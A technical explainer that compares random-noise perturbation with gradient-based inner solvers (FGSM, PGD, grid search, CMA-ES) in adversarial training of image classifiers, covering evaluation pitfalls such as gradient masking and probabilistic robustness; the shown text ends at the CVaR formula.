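# Random perturbation versus solving the inner maximisation in adversarial training

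## What is the inner maximisation, and what cheaper steps can replace it?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, to resist small deliberate changes in its inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a small change to each input that makes the model do badly, and the model then trains on the changed input. This search, called the inner maximisation, is an optimisation problem nested inside the larger problem of fitting the model. It usually takes up most of the computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. The substitute that needs the least computation is to skip the search and change the input at random.

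Such a search finds adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a small perturbation chosen to make the model answer wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, too little for the eye to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its answer. With a larger perturbation, a quarter of the range from black to white, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of its test images wrong, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

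### Two objectives

The usual mathematical form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution of such pairs. The model's weights are θ. The loss L increases as the model's prediction gets worse, δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. 𝔼 is an average over the data. For each input, the inner maximisation finds the allowed δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then chooses the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible. An "inner solver" is any procedure that attempts the inner maximisation, even if it does so poorly.

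The set S needs a size limit, the perturbation budget ε, and a norm in which to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, measures a perturbation by its largest single entry, so every number in the input may move by up to ε regardless of the others. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the perturbation may shift each one by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squares), so the entries share one limit. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, that allows a shift of about 2.3 in each of the image's 3,072 values, or 127 in a single value. Because the two budgets allow quite different perturbations, a robustness figure means little without its norm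 and ε.

Training requires the gradient of that inner maximum with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, one can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on x + δ. The theorem does not apply to most neural networks, because their loss is not smooth everywhere, and it requires the true maximiser, while practitioners have only an approximate one. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The choice of solver still matters, because an update computed at a point far from the maximum is not guaranteed to reduce the worst-case loss.

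Noise training has a different objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Random perturbation replaces the maximum with an average over draws from a fixed distribution r, such as the uniform distribution over the ℓ∞ box. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the worst-case objective is an upper bound on the noise objective, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out for uniform noise. However, the average can be low while the maximum is high if damaging perturbations are rare. For example, if the loss is 0.01 on 99.9% of the box and 10 on the rest, the average under uniform noise is about 0.02 and the maximum is 10.

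A random draw is a weak way to solve the inner maximisation, because it picks a point without regard to the loss there. It is enough for the noise objective, though, which averages the loss over random perturbations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single draw per training step gives an unbiased gradient estimate, and there is no inner problem to approximate.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) defines a maximisation over perturbations to a model's embeddings (its internal numerical representation of the input) and lists PGD, FGSM and a random direction scaled to the ℓ2 budget as alternative solvers. If the random direction does well in such a comparison, a poor solution to the worst-case problem may have been good enough, or the averaged problem may have suited the task.

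### Inner solvers, from weakest to strongest

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as a straight line near x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus the dot product of g and δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget each entry of δ can be set separately, and the best choice is +ε where g is positive and −ε where it is negative:

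$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This solves the inner maximisation exactly for logistic regression, but for a deep network its accuracy depends on how well the straight-line approximation holds over the whole distance ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

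The step size is α, and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. For the ℓ∞ box, this means clipping each value. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box and took seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. They considered several restarts per training step unnecessary because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

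Between pure noise and FGSM there is a continuum, and de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, give a formula that covers it:

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

A general single-step method draws noise η, takes one gradient step of size α from the noised input, and then applies ψ, which either clips the result to the budget ε or leaves it unchanged. It is FGSM when η is zero and α equals ε, noise alone when α is zero, and FGSM from a random start when both are nonzero and ψ clips.

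The natural unit of computation is the forward-backward pass, which runs the network on a batch of inputs and then propagates gradients back through it. Every method needs one pass to update the weights, and each gradient step in the search for a perturbation adds another.

| Inner solver | What it does | Forward-backward passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | adds noise, ignores the loss | 1 |
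| Worst of k draws | tries k draws, keeps the one with the highest loss | 1, plus k forward passes |
| FGSM | one gradient step of size ε | 2 |
| FGSM from a random start | noise, then one gradient step | 2 |
| PGD with S steps | S short gradient steps, each followed by projection | S + 1 |
| Exact solver | finds the true maximum | no fixed number |

*Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the same count for FGSM: one epoch, or pass through the training data, takes as much computation as two epochs of standard training. An epoch of seven-step PGD takes as much as eight. De Jorge and colleagues say ten-step PGD takes ten times as much computation as their single-step method, which matches a count of the attack's gradients alone. Including the weight update makes the ratio 11 to 2.

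Exact solvers take the most compute because finding the true worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for networks in general. PGD is also an approximation, and how close it comes to the worst case is partly an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that their experiment cannot rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that gradient steps seldom reach.

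The common approximations have changed little since. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still lists them as FGSM and multi-step PGD. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes PGD training as an approximation to the robust objective whose quality depends on the attack's strength, the number of restarts, the shape of the perturbation budget and the model's capacity.

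### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. The attack at test time is another attempt at the inner maximisation, and it can miss perturbations that would cause errors. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget.

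The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows how much this matters. With the same weights, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to standardise the test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, excluding defences with a random component. In all but one case, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had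 reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

Robust accuracy is now commonly measured with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled AutoAttack results for 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. On average, the models had 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%.

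The largest overestimates of robustness tend to come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction although damaging perturbations exist nearby. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this. The network's decisions stay the same, but its confidence in the correct class approaches 100% and the gradient of the standard loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, their improved PGD on the standard loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack cut it to 40.22%.

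Training with a weak inner solver can unintentionally produce masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) observed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against a single-step attack can reach a low training loss in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or the loss surface can become sharply curved around each data point, so that the straight-line approximation fails and the attack returns harmless perturbations.

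They checked this on an ImageNet classifier trained against a variant of FGSM, using a multi-step attack as a stand-in for the unknown true maximum. On a normally trained network the single-step attack achieved 19% of that maximum on average. On the adversarially trained one it achieved 7%. Testing such a model with the attack it trained on would make it look robust. (When the loss of robustness to multi-step attacks comes suddenly during training, the name for it is catastrophic overfitting.)

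Masking also upsets the ranking of solvers in the table, which makes it detectable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists warning signs, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is free of masking, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), which studied defences that inject noise into the network.

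AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it. Its accuracy was 85.5% under AutoAttack, 70.8% under an older attack built for randomised models, and 6.3% under a new attack they designed for this type of defence. Claims that randomness protects a model therefore need particular care.

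### What "enough" could mean

Whether a solver that uses little compute is good enough depends on what the model has to withstand. The strictest standard is worst-case robustness, under which the model fails if any perturbation within the budget is damaging, however unlikely it is to be found by chance. This standard is natural when an attacker chooses the input.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a looser one. Fix a distribution r over perturbations and a tolerance ρ, and require

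$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]\le\rho$$

where f(x + δ) is the model's prediction. With ρ at 0.01, the model must be right on at least 99% of random perturbations of x. An image on which one perturbation in a thousand causes an error passes this test and fails the worst-case one. For a sensor with random faults and no adversary, that may be all the protection required, though the result depends on how well r matches the faults that occur.

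In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to both worst-case and random perturbations, but lowered clean accuracy. Methods aimed at random perturbations, such as noise training, kept more clean accuracy but were less robust to worst-case perturbations.

A single accuracy figure for either standard is an average over the test set, so it doesn't show how errors are distributed across classes or groups. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean 50% in every class, or 80% for cars and 20% for cats. The gap between output classes is called class disparity. When the inputs describe people, the gap in predictions or errors between protected groups, such as the sexes, is called group disparity. Neither the min-max objective nor the noise objective includes these gaps, so solving either objective better could narrow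 or widen them.

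## Why does random noise usually miss the worst case, and when does it find it?

A random perturbation and a worst-case perturbation of the same size can change the loss by very different amounts. This is easiest to see in a model whose loss is linear in its inputs, because simple formulas then give both changes exactly.

### Three thousand inputs

Suppose that the model has d inputs, and that the gradient of the loss has d entries which differ in sign but all have the same size g. The perturbation budget lets each input move by up to ε. Moving one input by ε in the harmful direction raises the loss by εg. The worst perturbation does this to every input at once, and the increases add up:

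$$\text{worst increase} = \varepsilon\, d\, g$$

Uniform noise in the same box moves each input by a random amount between −ε and ε. Each contribution is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the average effect is zero. The variance of each contribution is ε²g²/3, and the variances of independent contributions add, which gives

$$\text{standard deviation under noise} = \varepsilon\, g\, \sqrt{d/3}$$

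For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. In units of εg, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 3,072, while noise typically moves it up or down by about 32, a ratio of 96. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) similarly explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the coordinates of an adversarial perturbation add up, while those of random noise tend to cancel.

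The ratio is √(3d) for any ε and g, so shrinking the budget does not narrow the gap between noise and the worst case, and larger images widen it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that for common architectures with freshly initialised weights, the worst-case increase grows with the square root of d. By the arithmetic above, the effect of noise then stays roughly constant. A test with random noise would therefore give about the same result at every resolution, although the network becomes more vulnerable as the resolution rises.

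An obvious remedy is to take k random draws and keep the worst. To give it the best chance, draw only corners of the box, where every input moves by the full +ε or −ε, since a linear loss has its maximum at a corner. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, limits the chance that a random corner reaches half the maximum:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{increase} \ge \tfrac12\,\varepsilon d g\big] \le e^{-d/8}$$

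For d = 3,072 this is e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. With k draws the chance is at most k times as large, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially with d. On average, the best of ten random corners reaches about 3% of the maximum, and the best of a million reaches about 9%. A single FGSM step reaches the maximum because the loss is linear.

### Six inputs

With six inputs, the box has only 64 corners, and one of them is the exact maximiser. A random corner therefore solves the inner maximisation with probability 1/64, and 200 random draws include the maximiser with probability 1 − (63/64)²⁰⁰, or about 96%. Seven of the 64 corners reach at least two-thirds of the maximum, and ten draws include at least one of those seven 69% of the time.

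Whether random noise can find the worst case depends more on how many inputs affect the loss than on how many there are. When the gradient entries differ in size, the worst increase in loss is ε times the sum of their absolute values, and the standard deviation of the change under uniform noise is ε/√3 times the square root of the sum of their squares. If only six of an image's 3,072 values affect the loss, and do so equally, the worst increase is about 4 standard deviations, compared with 96 if all of them did. With only six such values, a random corner of the ε-box has the right signs on all of them one time in 64.

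### The distance to an error

A classifier's prediction changes when a perturbation moves the input across the decision boundary, the surface that separates one predicted class from another. We can also compare noise with a worst-case perturbation by how large each must be to cross this boundary.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise longer than the shortest damaging perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. They defined robustness to noise as the largest length at which no more than a chosen fraction of random perturbations change the classifier's answer. For a fraction of 1%, this length is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times that of the shortest damaging perturbation. They also measured both lengths for a linear classifier that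 separates handwritten fours from fives, on images scaled to length 1. The average was 0.08 for worst-case perturbations and 0.97 for noise. The ratio of about 12 is within the theorem's range for 784 pixels, which is about 9 to 30.

A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers and to perturbations that are partly random. In their "semi-random" case, one picks a random subspace with m dimensions and then looks for the shortest damaging perturbation inside it. With r* for the shortest damaging perturbation overall and r_S for the shortest in the subspace, their result is that, with high probability,

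$$\|r_S\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

A random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space captures only about √(m/d) of the length of the most direct route to the decision boundary, so a perturbation confined to that subspace must be about √(d/m) times as long to reach the boundary. When m is 1, the search can only move along one random line, and the perturbation must be about √d times as long as in the worst case. When m equals d, the search covers the whole space and finds the worst case. The approximation is tight when m is in the hundreds and looser when m is 1.

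Searching even a small subspace can therefore be enough to find a small damaging perturbation. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is only ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see in a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by restricting perturbations to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. They found a combination that changed a network's answer to "Pineapple" without visibly changing the image.

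For nonlinear classifiers the theorem requires a boundary that is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature κ by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side: κ is one over that ball's radius at the most sharply bent point. Their condition, apart from a factor that depends on m and the required probability, is

$$\kappa\,\|r^*\|_2 \le 0.2\, m/d$$

The condition is strict because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so noise must travel about √d times the shortest distance before it crosses. Over that distance, even a gentle bend in the boundary matters. For pure noise on a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times its distance from the image. If the boundary bends towards the image more sharply than that, noise may reach it much sooner than the formula predicts.

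Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The average measured length was never more than 10% above the prediction. They did not measure κ itself, which is hard in high dimensions, but two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of three classes meet.

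The length of a perturbation says little about how many draws one would need. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the probability directly. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an input, and noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around that input, then

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{noise crosses the boundary}] \le \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{d/2}$$

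For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to ten times the distance to the boundary, the bound is about one in ten million per draw.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the successful attack. At least one perturbation changed the network's answer on 0.17% of the images when the radius was twice that length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, random perturbations at ten times the length succeeded on only 1.4% and 2.5% of the images for two standard networks.

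These figures support the claim that noise usually misses, but they are far higher than the flat-boundary bound allows. With noise ten times as long as the gradient attack's perturbation, 2,000 draws should have succeeded on at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. The gap may arise because the real boundaries curve towards the images. The gradient attack may also have missed the nearest point of the boundary. If the true distance were half the length of the attack's perturbation, the bound would be about 1% per draw, which would allow 2,000 draws to succeed on nearly every image.

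Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which noise does find errors in high dimensions. If typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as the dimension d grows, the chance that noise crosses it need not shrink towards zero. Random testing would expose such an extremely fragile classifier. The more dangerous case for a tester is a classifier with a small but real margin, which noise rarely crosses but a directed perturbation can.

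### What noise does to the loss during training

Noise whose first-order effect averages to zero can still change what a model learns. To see how, expand the loss around an input x, with H for the matrix of its second derivatives:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Now average over noise whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance η². The linear term disappears, as do the products of different entries. What remains is

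$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Training with small noise amounts to training without noise but with a penalty on the second derivatives of the loss. If the noise is uniform in the box, its variance η² in each coordinate is ε²/3.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, took a further step for models trained on squared error. There the second derivative of the loss has two parts. One is the sum of the squared first derivatives of the model's outputs. The other multiplies the outputs' second derivatives by the prediction error, meaning the output minus its target. At the minimum of the training objective, the average error at each input is of order η² or smaller, so the second part drops out at this level of approximation. With y_k for the model's outputs, the penalty becomes

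$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_k\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2$$

This is a Tikhonov regulariser, a classical penalty that favours smooth functions. Bishop assumes small noise, a large dataset, and a model flexible enough to fit the average target at every input.

For the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, Bishop divides each squared derivative of the output probability y_k by y_k(1 − y_k). This is equivalent to multiplying the squared derivative of the raw score, which the network converts into y_k, by y_k(1 − y_k). That weight is 0.25 when y_k is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y_k is 0.99, so the penalty on the score's sensitivity shrinks as the network's confidence grows.

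Worst-case training keeps the linear term, because the inner solver chooses δ to line up with the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the corresponding penalty and contrasted it with Bishop's. For an ℓ∞ budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

With an ℓ2 budget, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the sum of absolute values. Both expansions are accurate only for small perturbations, but the first-order prediction closely matched the experimental results.

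The worst-case penalty is proportional to the budget ε and the noise penalty to ε², so the noise penalty shrinks faster as the budget falls. The two penalties also differ in how they treat sensitivity spread across many inputs. For example, two models with one output each can have the same sum of squared derivatives, say 1, when the first responds to a single pixel value with a derivative of 1 and the second responds equally to all 3,072 values with derivatives of about 0.018. Bishop's noise penalty is the same for both. The sum of absolute derivatives is 1 for the first model and 55 for the second, so at the same prediction error, worst-case training penalises the second 55 times as heavily. Noise training therefore does not specifically discourage the thinly spread sensitivity that an ℓ∞ attack exploits.

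If the model already fits an input exactly, the gradient of the squared error there is zero, and so is the first-order penalty. The loss increase then comes from the second-order terms, and the gap between the worst perturbation and random noise is wider. If the output derivatives all have size g, the worst perturbation raises the loss by (εdg)²/2, while uniform noise raises it by ε²dg²/6 on average. The ratio is 3d, which for CIFAR-10 is 9,216, the square of the earlier 96.

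Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) argue in *Small Data, Big Noise* that random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient in high dimensions and gives only "weak, undirected regularization". "Weak" is a fair description for small noise, but Bishop's penalty can still make a model smoother and more accurate on new data.

### Rotations and translations

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, but it takes only one number to describe the rotation and two more to describe horizontal and vertical shifts. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied this three-parameter family, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10.

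They compared three inner solvers on the same networks. The first took 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three parameters (horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle) from a random start. The second tried ten random transformations and kept the worst. The third checked all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

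| Attack | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random transformation. Ten random draws did far more, with much less computation and without using the gradient. To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the transformation parameters. They found many low local maxima where gradient steps can get stuck and, on MNIST, large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. For pixel perturbations, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that the many local maxima have similar losses, so it matters little which one a search reaches.

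Low dimension helps random search here because gradient search loses its usual advantage and damaging transformations fill a noticeable part of the allowed set. If a fraction p of the transformations cause an error, k independent draws find one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Engstrom and colleagues report that a significant fraction of images fail on 20% or more of the grid points. Ten draws find an error 89% of the time when p is 20%, but less than 10% of the time when p is 1%. Images with so few damaging transformations may account for much of the remaining gap between ten draws and the grid.

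The same draws can serve as an inner solver during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on one random transformation per image and others on the worst of ten, then attacked both with the grid. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid attack was 58.9% after training on single transformations and 69.2% after training on the worst of ten. On MNIST, a single draw did nearly as well as the worst of ten, with 95.8% against 97.3%. On ImageNet, the figures were 32.9% and 52.8%, against 31.4% for normal training. Part of the ImageNet difference may reflect a poorer classifier, since training on single transformations lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 66.0%, while worst-of-ten training left it at 76.1%. Worst-of-ten training took roughly six times as long because each image needed ten forward passes and one backward pass.

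Random draws can do better if the training objective also penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its transformed version. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added this penalty in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. With randomly drawn transformations, it roughly matched adversarial training on worst-case accuracy and took much less computation.

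Their theory suggests why. They proved that if the model class contains predictors that give the same output for every transformed version of an image, then every minimiser of the worst-case loss is such a predictor. The average and worst-case losses over the transformations are equal for such a predictor, so penalising average variation can lead to a minimiser of the worst-case loss. In practice the model's output is only nearly constant. A small average variation then leaves much less room for a large exception when the transformation has three parameters than when the perturbation can change thousands of input values.

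### Between three parameters and three thousand

Some sets of perturbations are discrete, so they have no gradient to follow. Cohen and colleagues handle spelling errors by listing possible character edits to a sentence and using gradients of the model's loss to choose a damaging one. If the list is short enough, trying every edit finds the worst case exactly. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares random and grid search for choosing the settings of an attack on reinforcement-learning agents. As the number of random draws rose from 7 to 14, 28 and 56, random search came closer to the strongest attack found by grid search but never beat it.

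With a few dozen continuous parameters, a full grid search is infeasible and random draws already fall short of the worst case. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision networks on computer-generated scenes controlled by 13 to 69 parameters, such as lighting, layout and body pose. Their search covers every scene a program can generate instead of small changes to a given image, but the inner problem is still to find the parameters that give the largest error. They compared training on uniformly random scenes with training on scenes from CMA-ES, a gradient-free search method. It draws a group of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, checks which give the largest errors, and moves the distribution towards those.

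Nugent and Deng tested every network by attacking it with six search methods, each allowed a million tries, and by running it on the worst scenes found for the other networks.

| Task | Parameters | Worst error found after random training, relative to CMA-ES training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chairs, simple rooms | 13 | 2.22 times |
| Estimating surface angles | 25 | 1.63 times |
| Estimating human pose | 49 | 1.91 times |
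| Finding chairs, full rooms | 69 | 2.87 times |

The gap is largest with 69 parameters, but it does not grow steadily as parameters are added, so the shape of the loss must matter too. The surface-angle result was not statistically significant with five training runs per method, but it was when Nugent and Deng repeated the CMA-ES training fifteen times. In two of those fifteen runs, the network still had a worst error above 40 degrees, compared with a median of 24.5, so CMA-ES can miss failures as well.

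Keeping only the worst of the random draws helped much less than searching. One comparison method drew 256 random scenes per training step and learned from the worst 13. On the full rooms, its worst error was 2.49, compared with 2.50 for ordinary random training and 0.87 for CMA-ES training. On the pose task, the search cut the worst error from 742 to 389 millimetres but raised the median error from 16 to 27.

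For the surface-angle task, Nugent and Deng also counted where the training scenes fell in the parameter space. They divided the range of six parameters at a time into 262,144 cells and found that CMA-ES sampled the most visited 1% of cells 40 times as often as uniform sampling did. Uniform training would have to run 40 times as long to show the network as many scenes from those cells.

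## How robust is a model trained only on random noise?

If random perturbations seldom land near the worst one, a network trained only on them should stay easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 as a control for their first experiments with adversarial training. Those experiments trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The control networks trained on random changes of the same size. In one version, every pixel moved randomly up or down by the full 0.25, and in the other, each moved by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25.

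| Training | Error rate on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise, random amount per pixel | 90.4% |
| Noise, full 0.25 per pixel | 86.2% |
| FGSM examples mixed with clean images | 17.9% |

Neither kind of noise helped much, and both networks were on average more than 97% confident on the attacked images. The three-point gain from full-size noise may be chance, since Goodfellow and colleagues give a single figure for each network. It may also be a small real effect, because noise that always moves a pixel by the full budget has three times the variance of noise drawn uniformly within it, and Bishop's penalty is proportional to the variance.

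The 17.9% figure makes the adversarially trained network look more robust than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. When Robey and colleagues later trained a digit classifier with FGSM and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was only 19%. The noise results do not have this problem, because a network that fails against a one-step attack will do no better against a stronger one.

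Sutton and colleagues tried much larger noise on their two-class CIFAR-10 networks. During training only, an added layer perturbed each image afresh every time it came up. The noise came either from an ℓ∞ box with a half-width of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0, on pixel values from 0 to 1, or from an ℓ2 ball with a radius of 3.2, 16 or 32, which gives perturbations of about the same length as the corresponding box. The shortest successful attacks on their ordinary networks had an average length of only 0.35 to 1.5, depending on the pair of classes. Even the smallest box is three times as wide as the usual budget of 8/255, and the largest allows noise that turns a black pixel white. They concluded that training with even large noise does not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack and causes a large drop in accuracy. They suggest that noise might help more if the dimension of the data were reduced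 first.

This measure of susceptibility is coarse, however. It counts an image as susceptible if a step along the loss gradient changes the model's prediction at any tested length up to 5, which is ten times the common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. If noise training had lengthened the shortest successful attack from 1 to 4, the count would not have changed. The result is therefore good evidence that noise training does not remove adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that it gives no protection at small budgets.

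### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey and colleagues compared noise training with PGD training and their own method at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They measured each network's accuracy on clean images, under a PGD attack and under uniform random noise. They also counted the test images that each network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, which is probabilistic robustness with a tolerance ρ of 0.01.

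| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average accuracy under noise | Images right on at least 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 91.31% | 79.17% |
| Noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 91.15% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 84.15% | 82.32% |
| Conditional value-at-risk (their method) | 93.82% | 0.71% | 93.77% | 88.55% |

In these runs, noise training barely changed any of the four measures, including the two measured under random noise. PGD training gave substantial worst-case robustness but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The third method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and did best under random noise, but it still misclassified more than 99% of images under PGD attack.

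That method starts from the definition of probabilistic robustness, which counts errors, and extends it to a loss that a network can train on. For each input, consider the level that the loss exceeds on no more than a fraction ρ of random perturbations:

$$u^*(\rho)=\min\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)>u\big]\le\rho\big\}$$

When ρ is zero, this is the maximum loss, apart from perturbations that have no chance of occurring. When ρ is one half, it is the median loss. Training on u* directly is hard because it is neither smooth nor convex, so Robey and colleagues replace it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that investors use for the average loss in the worst outcomes. Here it is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations:

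$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\;0\big)\big]\Big\}$$

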